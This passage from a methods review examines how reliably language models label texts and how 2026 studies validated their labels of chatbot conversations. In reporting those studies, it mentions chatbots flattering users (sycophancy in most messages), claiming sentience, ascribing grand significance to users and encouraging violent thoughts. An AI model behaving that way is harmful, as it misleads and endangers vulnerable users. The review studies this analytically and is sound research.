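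The unanimity rule also removed any post on which the jurors differed. In the half of the dataset with equal numbers in each category, it removed only 18 of 518 candidates, but the generating models had been told to write posts that a person would find easy to interpret. High scores on such posts fit Nakamura and colleagues' finding that models do well on clear texts, but they don't measure how well models label texts on which people would disagree.

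ContentBench is more useful for comparing models with each other. On the balanced half, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that Gilardi and colleagues had tested, agreed with the jury on 79.6% of posts. Sarcasm caused most of the weaker models' errors. One post praises the robustness of a result that holds "provided participant 12 remains in the sample", and only 12 of the 59 models labelled it as criticism. The other half of the dataset contains only sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had mislabelled when Haman assembled them. Llama 3.2 3B labelled 4% of these correctly, but the best models labelled all of them correctly, so conclusions about sarcasm drawn from the models of 2023 are out of date.

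### Whether human labels are the truth

Two of the teams examined disagreements individually and judged which label was wrong. Ziems and colleagues read 50 texts from a Twitter emotion dataset, all chosen because every model had differed from the reference label. They decided that the reference label was wrong for at least 18 of the texts. They also judged many of the models' other answers to be defensible, since a text can express both love and joy. However, the dataset's labels did not come from experts, and selecting texts that every model got "wrong" makes label errors more likely.

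Halterman and Keith found nearly the opposite. They read 24 of Mistral 7B's answers on political violence in Pakistan and attributed half to the model's misreading or faulty reasoning, and only one to a wrong human label. In 50 answers on American protests, they attributed 26% to the model's reasoning and 10% to wrong human labels. In both studies the researchers made these judgements themselves. The results are easy to reconcile, because one team compared several models with doubtful labels and the other compared a weak model with labels from a detailed codebook. Whether the model or the human label is usually at fault depends on the quality of each, so it would be a mistake to favour either in general.

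Pangakis and colleagues argue that researchers must always validate a model against human labels, preferably from experts. They argue that this will remain necessary as models improve, because instructions can still be unclear and concepts difficult. Nakamura and colleagues deny that the human label should always be preferred when it differs from the model's. The positions differ less in practice than they sound, because Nakamura and colleagues also want people to label a small random sample first, and would exclude any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other.

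Pangakis and colleagues treat the human labels as the standard and revise the instructions where the model's labels differ. Nakamura and colleagues instead propose running several models, having people read the texts on which the models disagree, and revising the codebook until clearer rules no longer help. For texts that remain undecided, they would report a range of estimates rather than force a label.

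Reading the texts on which models disagree is an efficient way to find unclear rules, and the outside experts' results support this. But this method misses the texts on which all the models make the same mistake, because nobody has a reason to look at them. Those texts can turn up only in the random sample, and only if people label it before seeing the models' answers.

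## Experiments that vary the examples, the wording and the model

Labels can also change with the examples in the prompt, the wording of the question, or the version of the model, even when the text and the definition stay the same. Researchers comparing a model with human coders usually fix these choices and report one score. Other experiments use the same texts throughout and change one part of the set-up at a time to measure how much the labels change.

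### Adding examples to the prompt

In *Using Large Language Models for Coding German Open-Ended Survey Responses*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had three models sort 5,072 short answers into 22 categories. The answers came from members of a German survey panel, who were explaining why they take part. The researchers used GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral NeMo. One prompt gave only the category names, another added a description of each, and a few-shot prompt gave one example answer per category. The researchers scored the results with macro F1, the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, which counts rare categories as much as common ones.

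GPT-4o scored about 0.7 with every prompt, and its best score, 0.71, came with the examples. Both open models scored 0.18 higher with the examples than with the bare list of names. Some of that gain came from answering in the required form, as the number of Mistral NeMo's outputs that gave no category or several fell by almost four fifths. Ambiguity explains little of GPT-4o's shortfall, because the two people who first labelled the answers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91.

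Examples seem to help most when the prompt lacks something basic. In *From Inductive to Deductive*, Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4's kappa with human analysts when labelling software requirements rose from 0.54 without examples to 0.73 with three. But their zero-shot prompt asked for a one-word category without listing the permitted ones, so the examples also showed the model the analysts' vocabulary, which a list would have done as well.

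In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) tried every combination of three additions to a bare list of labels: descriptions, short notes on tricky cases, and examples. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted titles of US congressional bills by policy topic and classified survey answers as emotional or neutral. A single addition brought most of the improvement. Further additions usually helped a little more, but sometimes lowered the score.

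Researchers most need to compare a full codebook with the same codebook plus examples. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, using the three codebooks that Halterman and Keith had used. Their "codebook only" prompt still contained some examples, because codebooks often include a few. For the few-shot prompts, a program searched thousands of human-labelled texts and added the 8 to 20 most similar to the text being labelled. The scores are F1, weighted by how common each category is.

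| Model and task | Codebook only | Codebook and similar examples | Similar examples, no codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, American protests | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B, violence in Pakistan | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B, party manifestos | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, American protests | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, violence in Pakistan | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
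| Llama 3.3 70B, party manifestos | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The examples helped a lot on two tasks and hardly at all on protests. Once they were in the prompt, the codebook added almost nothing, and for Llama it lowered the score on two of the three tasks. The choice of examples also mattered, since randomly chosen ones lowered F1 in all 12 comparisons that Mishra and colleagues ran.

They then left out the language model and gave each text the most common label among its retrieved examples. On the Pakistan and manifesto texts, this rule recovered between 74% and 93% of Mistral's gain. Mistral apparently did much the same, following the labels of similar texts. This is a reasonable way to get accurate labels, but it requires many human-labelled texts, and the resulting accuracy is weak evidence that the model applies the written definitions.

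A researcher who has thousands of human labels can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on them. Von der Heyde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 4,048 of the German answers, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.87 on the other 1,024. Much of the improvement came from entries such as "???" and "don't know", which the coders put under "no reason" and GPT-4o had often left unlabelled. Fine-tuning taught the model this convention, though an explicit rule in the prompt might have partly done the same.

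Small models fine-tuned for a task can outperform larger models that are only prompted. Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, classified the reasons scientific papers cite other papers. On their two datasets, the best prompts for eight open models reached a macro F1 of 0.62 and 0.76, while much smaller fine-tuned models reached 0.70 and 0.85. Pangakis and Wolken found that GPT-4 beat BERT, a smaller, older model, on 18 of 27 tasks when BERT had 250 training texts, but lost on 10 of 14 when BERT had 1,000.

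A fine-tuned labeller may keep reproducing the coders' earlier decisions after the researcher has revised the codebook. Mishra and colleagues moved each definition to a different category name and checked whether the models followed the new meanings or the old ones. Before fine-tuning, Mistral 7B followed the new definitions on only 3% to 13% of texts. After fine-tuning on the original labels, both models they tested used the old meanings more often on every dataset, by 5 to 29 percentage points.

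### The order, balance and labels of the examples

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues showed that GPT-3 tended to repeat the most frequent label among the examples in its prompt, and also the label of the last example. The invented prompt for emotional validation above has two "yes" examples followed by one "no", so the majority would bias the model towards "yes" and the last example would bias it towards "no".

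Their remedy was to calibrate the model's label probabilities. The researcher gives the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", and sees which label it rates most probable. The researcher then adjusts the probabilities to remove that bias and applies the same adjustment to the real texts. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial providers do not always reveal.

Balancing the labels in the examples is difficult when a category is rare. A set in natural proportions might contain no positive cases, while an even split suggests that the category is common. For their emotion task, Gunes and colleagues added, among other things, a note encouraging the model to match their own estimate of how common each label was. Such a note may well raise F1, but it is risky in a study meant to measure prevalence, because the result will partly repeat the researchers' guess.

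A few-shot prompt may lack examples of some categories. Bezerra and Amancio point out that three examples leave half of a six-category scheme without an example, and the validation prompt above has no example of "uncertain". Bezerra and Amancio also tried six examples, one per category, but with only 92 test sentences they could not tell whether the missing examples had reduced accuracy.

The order of the examples affects accuracy even when the examples are good. Lu and colleagues reported in 2022 that reordering a fixed set could change accuracy by tens of percentage points on some tasks. More recent models appear less sensitive to order. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, gave 15 models ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 points when they reordered a set, compared with 2.3 points when they replaced the examples. If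 the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of ten orders would typically be about six points apart. Many of the differences that researchers report between prompts are smaller than that.

GPT-5 Nano was the only commercial model among those tested. Its standard deviation was 2.3 points across different orders of the examples and 2.0 across different choices of examples, so it was no steadier than many of the small open models. Larger commercial models may be steadier, but Li and colleagues did not test them. They also kept the balance of labels fixed, with two examples per category in every classification prompt.

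A researcher with some human labels can try several orders for the examples and keep the best. In Li and colleagues' classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach more than 98% of the best available order's accuracy. However, when they moved the best order from one set of mathematics problems to another, it did no better than a random one. Von der Heyde and colleagues instead reshuffled the categories and examples for every survey answer. This prevents one unlucky order from biasing labels across the whole corpus in the same direction, though it doesn't make any single label more reliable. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) reports that moving identical examples to another part of the prompt also changed the performance of Llama 3 and Mixtral models.

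In 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and accuracy often fell only modestly. A common explanation, which *When Context Sticks* (2026) repeats, is that examples help partly by showing the model which labels exist and what format to use.

Mishra and colleagues found that example labels can matter a great deal when they are consistently wrong. In one test, they gave every definition a new category name but left the old labels on the examples. Mistral 7B's average F1 under the new scheme was between 0.02 and 0.03. When they relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the task. This is compatible with the finding on random labels, because random labels contain no pattern to learn, whereas labels that are all wrong in the same way do. Consistent errors are also more likely in practice.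 For example, a researcher may narrow a definition but forget to relabel the examples, which then still follow the old definition.

### Paraphrases of one instruction

Two researchers with the same codebook will phrase the question differently. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, calls the stability of a model's labels across such paraphrases inter-prompt reliability, by analogy with agreement between human coders. For two prompts $i$ and $j$ and $N$ texts, the measure is the share of texts that receive the same label from both:

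$$\text{PAR}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[p_i(x) = p_j(x)\right]$$

PAR stands for pairwise agreement rate, $p_i(x)$ is the label that prompt $i$ produces for text $x$, and the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With $P$ prompts, the average over all pairs is

$$\mu_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{2}{P(P-1)}\sum_{i<j} \text{PAR}_{i,j}$$

This is raw agreement, not corrected for chance, so it can be high because one label is common. Liu also reports the standard deviation over the pairs, which shows whether a few odd prompts account for most of the disagreement.

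Liu wrote 20 versions of an instruction to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a place or a person. Half were formal and half conversational, and the temperature was zero. GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 81% with the best version and 55% with the worst. Llama 3.1 8B's ranged from 76% to 39%. The gap between GPT-4o mini's best and worst prompts would be hard to predict from their wording. The best asked the model to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer, and the worst asked what kind of answer someone posing the question would expect. On average, GPT-4o mini's labels from two different prompts matched for about 71% of the questions.

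Both prompts listed the six categories without defining them. A full codebook would probably narrow the range, because the labels would depend less on the phrasing. But one person wrote all 20 versions, and a group of researchers would probably have written more varied ones.

Wide variation of this kind also makes it easy to overstate performance. If a researcher tries 20 prompts and reports only the best, the reported accuracy partly reflects luck, unless it is confirmed on new texts. Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott (2025), in *How to train your stochastic parrot*, guarded against this by publicly registering the text of their few-shot prompts before running the analysis.

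Liu proposes running several paraphrases of the prompt and taking the majority label. With five prompts per vote, average agreement for GPT-4o mini rose from 0.71 to nearly 0.9, and with ten it reached 0.95. Accuracy improved by about 9%. Some of the gain in agreement may come simply from overlap, because two groups of ten drawn from 20 prompts can share members. Ten prompts also cost ten times as much as one, although three already removed much of the variation.

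### Repeated runs and temperature

At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely continuation and so give the same label every time, but hosted models are not completely consistent. Gunes and colleagues sent identical prompts repeatedly at temperature zero and got labels that varied, with the amount of variation depending on the model and the prompt. One cause is rounding. Calculations on shared hardware can run in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounded results, and this can change the label when two labels are almost equally likely.

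Labels often vary little when the same prompt is run again. Von der Heyde and colleagues ran each prompt twice, and Mistral NeMo's labels were identical both times. The intraclass correlation between runs was 0.99 for GPT-4o and 0.94 or 0.95 for Llama. This measure is designed for numerical scores, so its exact value means little for 22 unordered categories, but the runs were clearly very similar.

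A model may be uncertain about a label even if it gives the same one on nearly every run. If it gives "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49%, it will answer "yes" almost every time at temperature zero, but its answers will vary more at a higher temperature. Pangakis and Wolken labelled each text at least five times at a temperature of 0.7, and about 85% of the labels came out the same every time. Those labels were considerably more accurate than the ones that varied, so repeated runs can be used to find texts for a person to check. On the seven tasks where they compared several temperatures, they saw no clear relationship between temperature and labelling quality, measured by F1.

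Batching several texts into one prompt can also change their labels. Many researchers send one text per prompt, but Gunes and colleagues also sent groups of up to 1,000. In more than half of the configurations of the bill-sorting task, some larger batch size was more accurate than one text at a time, which also cost more. But the other texts in a batch become part of the context, so a text's label may depend on which others are sent with it. Von der Heyde and colleagues sent every answer separately to avoid that.

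### New versions of a model

A provider can update a hosted model without changing its name. To check whether updates had affected their results, Pangakis and Wolken ran 14 of their tasks with GPT-4 in April 2023 and again in November. On average, accuracy rose by 0.007 and F1 by 0.022. These small changes are reassuring, but the test covered only one model over seven months, and small average changes can hide many individual labels that changed in opposite directions.

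A change of model matters most in studies that continue for years. The German panel asked its question annually from 2014 to 2020. If one model labelled the early answers and its successor labelled the later ones, a fall in the share of people who take part "for fun" could be due to the respondents or to the new model. Labelling some of the early answers with both models would separate the two explanations. Once the provider has withdrawn the old model, its saved labels remain, but nobody can use it to label new texts or test it with a different prompt.

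Researchers can avoid this by downloading an open model and keeping the exact files. Bezerra and Amancio ran all eight of their models locally, partly because a provider's default settings can change without notice. But in von der Heyde and colleagues' study, neither of the open models performed nearly as well as GPT-4o. A fine-tuned GPT-4o is even harder to preserve because it exists only on the provider's servers.

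Switching to a model that reasons at length before answering does not always improve the labels either. Bezerra and Amancio tested eight models, including three of this kind. Those three were no more accurate than the models that answered directly, and they took between 22 and 653 times as long per request. All eight models were small, with at most 20 billion parameters, so the largest reasoning models may do better.

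### Two choices for chatbot conversations

Two teams that labelled chatbot conversations in 2026 used a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash but made opposite decisions about examples. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, wrote up to 12 positive and negative examples for each code and explained why each did or did not fit. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, chose a zero-shot prompt to avoid bias towards "surface patterns in the example set". Chu, Wu and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, while Moore and colleagues kept the default of 1.

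It is reasonable to worry that a model will learn surface patterns from the examples. If every example of validation contains the words "it makes sense", the model may look for that phrase instead of the behaviour. Mishra and colleagues' finding that models follow the labels of similar texts gives this worry some support, but their program had picked the examples for their similarity, and a fixed set would seldom resemble the text so closely. Negative examples, especially near misses, partly address the problem.

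The choice also depends on the form of the task. Moore and colleagues' labeller scored how well a message fitted each code, so positive and negative examples could mark that code's boundary. Chu and colleagues' labeller had to choose one of seven categories for each chatbot reply, so any examples would have had to be balanced across all seven. Neither approach is clearly better on the evidence from other tasks. A team with a validation sample can find out which works better for its own codebook by testing both prompts on part of the sample and keeping the rest for the final score.

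### Labels that are stable and wrong

Stable labels can still be wrong. In Liu's second task, models graded 1,200 fact-checked claims on PolitiFact's six-step scale, from "true" to "pants on fire". Liu scored each answer by its distance from the correct grade, with 1 for an exact match and 0 for the opposite end of the scale. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.76 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.71. Scores hardly varied across the 20 prompts, with a standard deviation below 0.01. Liu concludes that wording has little effect on tasks anchored in factual knowledge, but also warns of "stubborn consistency", in which a model gives the same wrong answer however the prompt is worded.

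The Llama result is weaker than it looks. The sample had 200 claims for each grade. If the grades are evenly spaced, a program that answered "half true" to everything would score 0.70, almost the same as Llama, and would be perfectly stable. The models' exact grades were also less stable than the scores suggest. Any two prompts gave the same grade for 46% to 71% of the claims, and only about 30% of the grades were correct. Majority voting would make such labels more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

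GPT-4o showed a similar weakness in the German survey. Its two runs produced almost identical labels, but it missed more than 60% of the answers that human coders had labelled "no reason". A check for repeatability alone would not have revealed that it was undercounting respondents who had no reason to give.

Some errors come from the codebook. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), also by Halterman and Keith, argues that a more accurate model cannot correct the bias from an incomplete definition. If a researcher means to leave out supportive rallies, but the codebook doesn't mention them, a model may count them as protests every time, however the prompt is worded.

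## Outside studies of chatbot conversations and their validation checks

Conversations with chatbots are harder to label than survey answers or news sentences. They can run to thousands of messages, one message may contain both a confession and a request, and roleplay can look just like a sincere statement. Chatbot companies hold most of the records, so outside researchers depend on chat histories donated by users, public collections and experiments. Several teams published studies of these conversations in 2026 and compared at least some of their labels with human ones.

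### Twenty-eight codes for delusional conversations

Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages, almost half of them from two people's conversations. The team drafted 53 codes and cut them to 28 over three rounds, rewriting definitions where the model's labels differed from their own. Some codes cover things the user does, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others cover things the chatbot does, such as presenting itself as sentient.

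The labeller, Gemini 3 Flash, received one message, the three messages before it and the definition of a code. It had to write a short rationale, quote the supporting words, and score the match from 0 to 10. The cutoff for a "yes" was 7 for most codes, but the team used 9 for the codes about self-harm and violence and for a few others. A stricter cutoff should give fewer false positives, though it also misses more true cases.

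For each code, the team then took ten messages that the model had matched to it and ten random ones, 560 in all. Three team members labelled each message without seeing the model's answer. Their agreement was 0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, and the model's kappa with their majority label was 0.566. Moore and colleagues call these figures comparable, but this overstates the model's performance, because the majority of three people is a steadier reference than any one person. A fourth coder as good as the other three should agree with the majority better than the three agree with each other.

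The overall kappa also averages over codes of very different quality.

| Code | Reported share of messages | Precision | Kappa, model and majority | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of the chatbot's | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of the user's | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot summarises what the user said | 36.3% of the chatbot's | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
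| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user | 37.5% of the chatbot's | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Each row rests on only 20 messages, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to be due to chance. The model was wrong in 1 of the 14 messages where it reported a claim of sentience, and in 9 of the 13 where it reported grand significance. If the error rate for grand significance held throughout the logs and the model missed no cases, the true share would be about 12%, not 37.5%. Because this estimate is based on only 13 messages, anything from 5% to 22% is plausible.

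The human coders also hardly agreed with each other about grand significance, so the definition is probably part of the problem. That doesn't explain the result for summaries, where the coders agreed well but the model marked nine messages "yes" and the majority of coders marked only three. Moore and colleagues think the model was right about at least one of the nine, a reply that restated the user's question and that all three coders had marked "no".

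The study also reports that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic. A message counts as sycophantic if any of six codes applies, so false positives on each code add to the total. The percentage is therefore likely to be too high, but sycophancy was probably still common, because the code for affirming the user had a precision of 0.83.

For another code, dismissing counterevidence, accuracy was 100% because neither the model nor the majority said yes to any of the 20 messages. The ten messages the team had selected as matches evidently fell below the final cutoff of 9, so the sample does not show whether the model can recognise this behaviour.

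### Reading every flagged message

Two authors read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They kept 69 of the 81 suicidal labels (85%) and 82 of the 133 violent ones (62%), and used only those in their results. In the 20-message samples, both codes had eight of ten flagged messages correct and a kappa of 0.80. Those samples were too small to show that the code for violent thoughts was much less precise than the one for suicidal thoughts.

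Reading every flagged message is a good way to catch false positives, and it is practical when a category is rare, but it can't find the cases the model missed. About half of the messages came from users, so if the model overlooked one suicidal message in every 5,000 user messages, it would have missed about 40, more than half as many as the team confirmed. Checking ten random messages per code is very unlikely to reveal an error that rare. Moore and colleagues also point out that people often talk about suicide in euphemisms.

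The review covered users' messages but not the chatbots' replies. The study reports that chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but in the validation sample a majority of the human coders confirmed only three of the ten messages that the model had labelled as encouraging violence. The coders agreed closely with each other on these messages (kappa 0.88), so ambiguity doesn't explain the result. The labels may be more accurate directly after a user has voiced violent thoughts. The team did not measure this, though it would have meant reading the replies to only 82 messages. Moore and colleagues recommend the tool only for broad statistics or for finding messages that people then label.

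### Replies to vulnerable users

Chu and colleagues studied about 47,000 turns from conversations with GPT-4.1 and two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika. They sorted user messages into five states: distress with an outside cause, distress from within, seeking help, expressing a belief, and not vulnerable. They sorted chatbot replies into seven categories: pushback (which includes setting a boundary or referring the user to outside help), expressions of care, practical advice, follow-up questions, emotional validation, agreement with a belief, and other. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the user messages and chatbot replies in separate passes, each time with up to four earlier turns as context.

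Two of the authors independently labelled 300 exchanges. Their kappa with each other was 0.66, while Gemini's was 0.70 with one and 0.59 with the other. Each figure compares two individual coders, so this is a fairer test than comparing Gemini with a majority vote, and by this measure Gemini did about as well as a third author would.

Gemini missed most of the pushback. Against the two authors' labels, its recall was 0.29 and 0.34, and its precision was 0.85 and 0.92. It labelled 480 replies as pushback, or 2.1% of the total, and at those error rates the true share would be about 6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also found more pushback than Gemini when it relabelled the GPT-4.1 conversations, with 2.9% rather than 0.97% in the first week and 6.0% rather than 2.5% in the fourth.

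The prompt probably caused some of these misses. It asked for the one label that matched the dominant intention of the whole reply, so a reply that comforted the user at length and then gently disagreed would count as validation. The published prompt and codebook also differ. In the codebook, a reply can be labelled a follow-up question "with or without preceding validation", but the prompt limits that label to questions with no emotional validation. The definitions of care and advice differ in the same way. If the authors labelled by the codebook, as seems likely, some of the disagreement arose because they and the model followed different rules.

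Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their pushback rates are lower bounds, and the increase over four weeks appears with both labellers. Their account of what increased is less secure because it covers only the replies that Gemini had already labelled as pushback. In those replies, boundary-setting and referrals made up almost all of the growth, and real disagreement only 8%. The researchers prompted Gemini to choose the pushback label whenever a reply mentioned a hotline or a professional, which makes referrals much easier to catch than mild disagreement. The two thirds of pushback replies that Gemini missed could therefore contain a larger share of disagreement.

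The other main finding, that GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the weeks went on, has better support. Gemini's precision and recall in labelling follow-up questions were both close to 0.80 when measured against either author's labels.

### Purpose, intent and success in ordinary use

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 crowd workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. GPT-5 mini, which comes from the same company as ChatGPT, sorted conversations by purpose (work, coursework or personal) and by intent (asking for information, doing a task, or expressing something). One author labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's labels. Agreement between the model and that author, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for purpose and 0.55 for intent.

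Even the purpose labels had errors, mostly in one direction. GPT-5 mini labelled personal use as work in 15 of the 194 conversations. About a fifth of all conversations were labelled as work, and if the same error rate held throughout, more than a third of those were really personal. Correcting this error would strengthen the study's main conclusion that personal use outweighs work.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tried to measure whether chatbots accomplish what users want, using conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the public WildChat collection. The study is only partly an outside one, because it uses Microsoft's data and Tomlinson works there. GPT-4o mini labelled each conversation as completed, partially completed or not completed. Both authors then labelled 300 WildChat conversations. The kappa between them was only 0.25, and the model's kappa was 0.29 with one and 0.12 with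 the other.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 paid participants a chatbot and told some of them that it was either more or less advanced than it was. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled each participant's messages as collaborative or directive. The paper describes the model's agreement with human coders as fair and the coders' agreement with each other as moderate. By the usual convention, fair means a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 and moderate means 0.41 to 0.60.

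| What the model labelled | Human reference | Kappa, model and people | Kappa among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, coursework or personal (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella) | One author, 194 conversations | 0.82 | Not measured |
| User states and chatbot replies (Chu and colleagues) | Two authors, 600 turns | 0.70 and 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 28 codes (Moore and colleagues) | Majority of three authors, 560 messages | 0.57 | 0.61 |
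| Asking, doing or expressing (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella) | One author, 194 conversations | 0.55 | Not measured |
| Collaborative or directive (Morabito and colleagues) | Human coders, a sample of messages | "Fair" | "Moderate" |
| Task completed (Hicke and Tomlinson) | Two authors, 300 conversations | 0.29 and 0.12 | 0.25 |

The table gives only a rough ranking, since the studies differ in how they drew their samples and in how many categories they used.

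### What separates the good labels from the poor ones

Coursework, like most topics, is easy to recognise from the text, and GPT-5 mini labelled it with an F1 of about 0.95. Whether a chatbot completed a task can be harder to judge, because it depends on what the user wanted, which the user may never have said.

Conversations also do not always fit one category. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 400 conversations that the model had labelled as expressing, and hardly any contained only emotion. In a typical one, a user describes symptoms and worries and then asks what a new medicine does. A person may label this asking while the model labels it expressing, and one of them has to be wrong because only one label is allowed. Two yes/no questions, one about disclosure and one about requests, would avoid the conflict.

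Missing rules cause other failures. The Hicke and Tomlinson prompt did not explain how to label a conversation in which the user has no task, such as when someone types "Hi", the chatbot asks how it can help, and the conversation ends. One author tended to label such conversations not completed and the other completed. This combination of labels accounts for 51 of their 97 disagreements, and an extra category for conversations without a task would have removed many of them. Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that the model was mostly detecting whether the user had a concrete task, and they interpret their completion rates accordingly. Their finding that frequent users complete more tasks may therefore mean that frequent users make more definite requests.

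The labels in Morabito and colleagues may have a similar problem. When inventing acronyms, people told that their chatbot was weaker than it was sent more messages that the model labelled as collaborative, and they also wrote longer messages. If the labeller tends to label short messages as orders, the difference in length could account for some of the apparent difference in collaboration. Comparing human labels within messages of similar length would test this.

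A model can also mislabel text when the rules are clear. In the study by Moore and colleagues, the model labelled a plea to put down a knife as discouraging violence against others, although the user seemed to be at risk of self-harm and the definition explicitly excluded that case.

### Classifiers reused without a new check

Researchers often reuse a published prompt so they can compare their results with earlier ones. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also sorted conversations into 24 topics using OpenAI's published categories and prompt. They checked purpose and intent against human labels, but for topics they only compared the overall shares with OpenAI's. Similar shares are weak evidence of accuracy, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out and two models that make the same errors can produce similar shares. The two studies also cover different populations, so even correct labels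 could give different shares.

Hicke and Tomlinson took a similar shortcut when labelling the user's intent and the subject of the conversation. They based their prompts closely on those of a 2024 study and cited its kappas of 0.57 and 0.70 between GPT-4 and human labels. But they used a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, on their own conversations. An agreement score applies to a particular model, prompt and set of texts, and all three had changed to some degree. They ran a new check for task completion, but only on WildChat, although most of their conclusions concern Bing Copilot. Their results show that the two sets of users behave very differently.

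Changing a borrowed definition also means that its earlier validation no longer applies. OpenAI's scheme uses "expressing" for anything that is neither asking nor doing. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella narrowed it to sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and added an "other" category. The change is sensible, but they needed their own check to learn how often the model misapplied the label.

### How precision and recall bias a count

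For "expressing", GPT-5 mini had a recall of 0.78 and a precision of 0.35. Together, these figures determine how far off a count will be:

$$\frac{\text{reported cases}}{\text{true cases}} = \frac{TP + FP}{TP + FN} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{0.78}{0.35} \approx 2.2$$

Suppose 100 conversations truly belong in the "expressing" category, and the model finds 78 of them. Those 78 are 35% of the conversations it labels as expressing, so it applied the label to about 223 conversations, about 145 of them wrongly.

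Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that expressing grew from a few percent of conversations to roughly a fifth. Dividing a fifth by 2.2 gives about 9%. They reasonably call their figure a noisy upper bound, but a reader who sees only the headline share would not guess that it might be double the true one.

The multiplier of 2.2 is uncertain because the rounded precision, recall and accuracy fit a sample with only 9 or 18 truly expressive conversations. The multiplier also changes with how common the category is. Suppose a model finds 78% of the true cases and wrongly labels 7% of everything else. If the true share is 5%, it reports about 10.5%, more than double. If the true share is 20%, it reports about 21%, which is almost right. False positives come from conversations outside the category, and these become fewer relative to the true cases as the category grows. A single multiplier therefore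 can't be applied to every country or year, and formal corrections have to account for how common the category is.

The reported share of expressing was only a few percent at first, so the model can't have been producing many false positives then. The later growth therefore reflects some change in the conversations, but the labels can't show whether people expressed themselves more or just added more personal detail to their requests. Human labels from both early and late conversations would help to distinguish the two.

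Kappa does not reveal any of this because it treats false positives and missed cases alike. In a hypothetical example, three models label the same 1,000 messages, 100 of which truly belong to the category.

| | True cases found | False positives | Reported count | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced errors | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Mostly false positives | 90 | 103 | 193 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
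| Only missed cases | 41 | 0 | 41 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

All three have the same kappa, but one gives the right number, one gives nearly double and one gives less than half. A single kappa is even less informative when there are several categories, because good labels for the common categories can outweigh bad ones for a rare category. "Asking" and "doing" had F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.77, which kept the overall kappa at 0.55 despite poor precision for "expressing".

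The direction of the bias can also depend on whose labels are the reference. In the study by Chu and colleagues, recall divided by precision for each of the two authors is the ratio of the model's count to that author's count.

| Chatbot reply | Multiple of one author's count | Multiple of the other's |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Emotional validation | 1.54 | 0.72 |
| Expression of care | 0.65 | 0.71 |
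| Agreement with a belief | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Pushback | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Both authors' labels imply that the model undercounts pushback by almost two thirds. For emotional validation, the model counts 50% more cases than one author and about 25% fewer than the other. Until the authors agree on what counts as validation, there is no single correct count to compare the model's with.

### Samples drawn by predicted label

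A random sample contains few cases of a rare category, so many researchers add texts that the model has already labelled "yes". This improves the estimate of precision but distorts the estimate of recall.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 messages belong to a category. The model labels 500 messages, 400 of them correctly, so its precision and recall are both 0.80. A researcher then checks 100 of the model's yeses and 100 of its noes. The checked yeses contain about 80 true cases. The model's 9,500 noes include the 100 cases it missed, so a sample of 100 noes will contain about one. In the combined sample, the model seems to have found 80 of 81 true cases, a recall of 0.99. To estimate the real recall, the researcher has to weight each checked "no" by 95 and each checked "yes" by five, the number of messages each represents.

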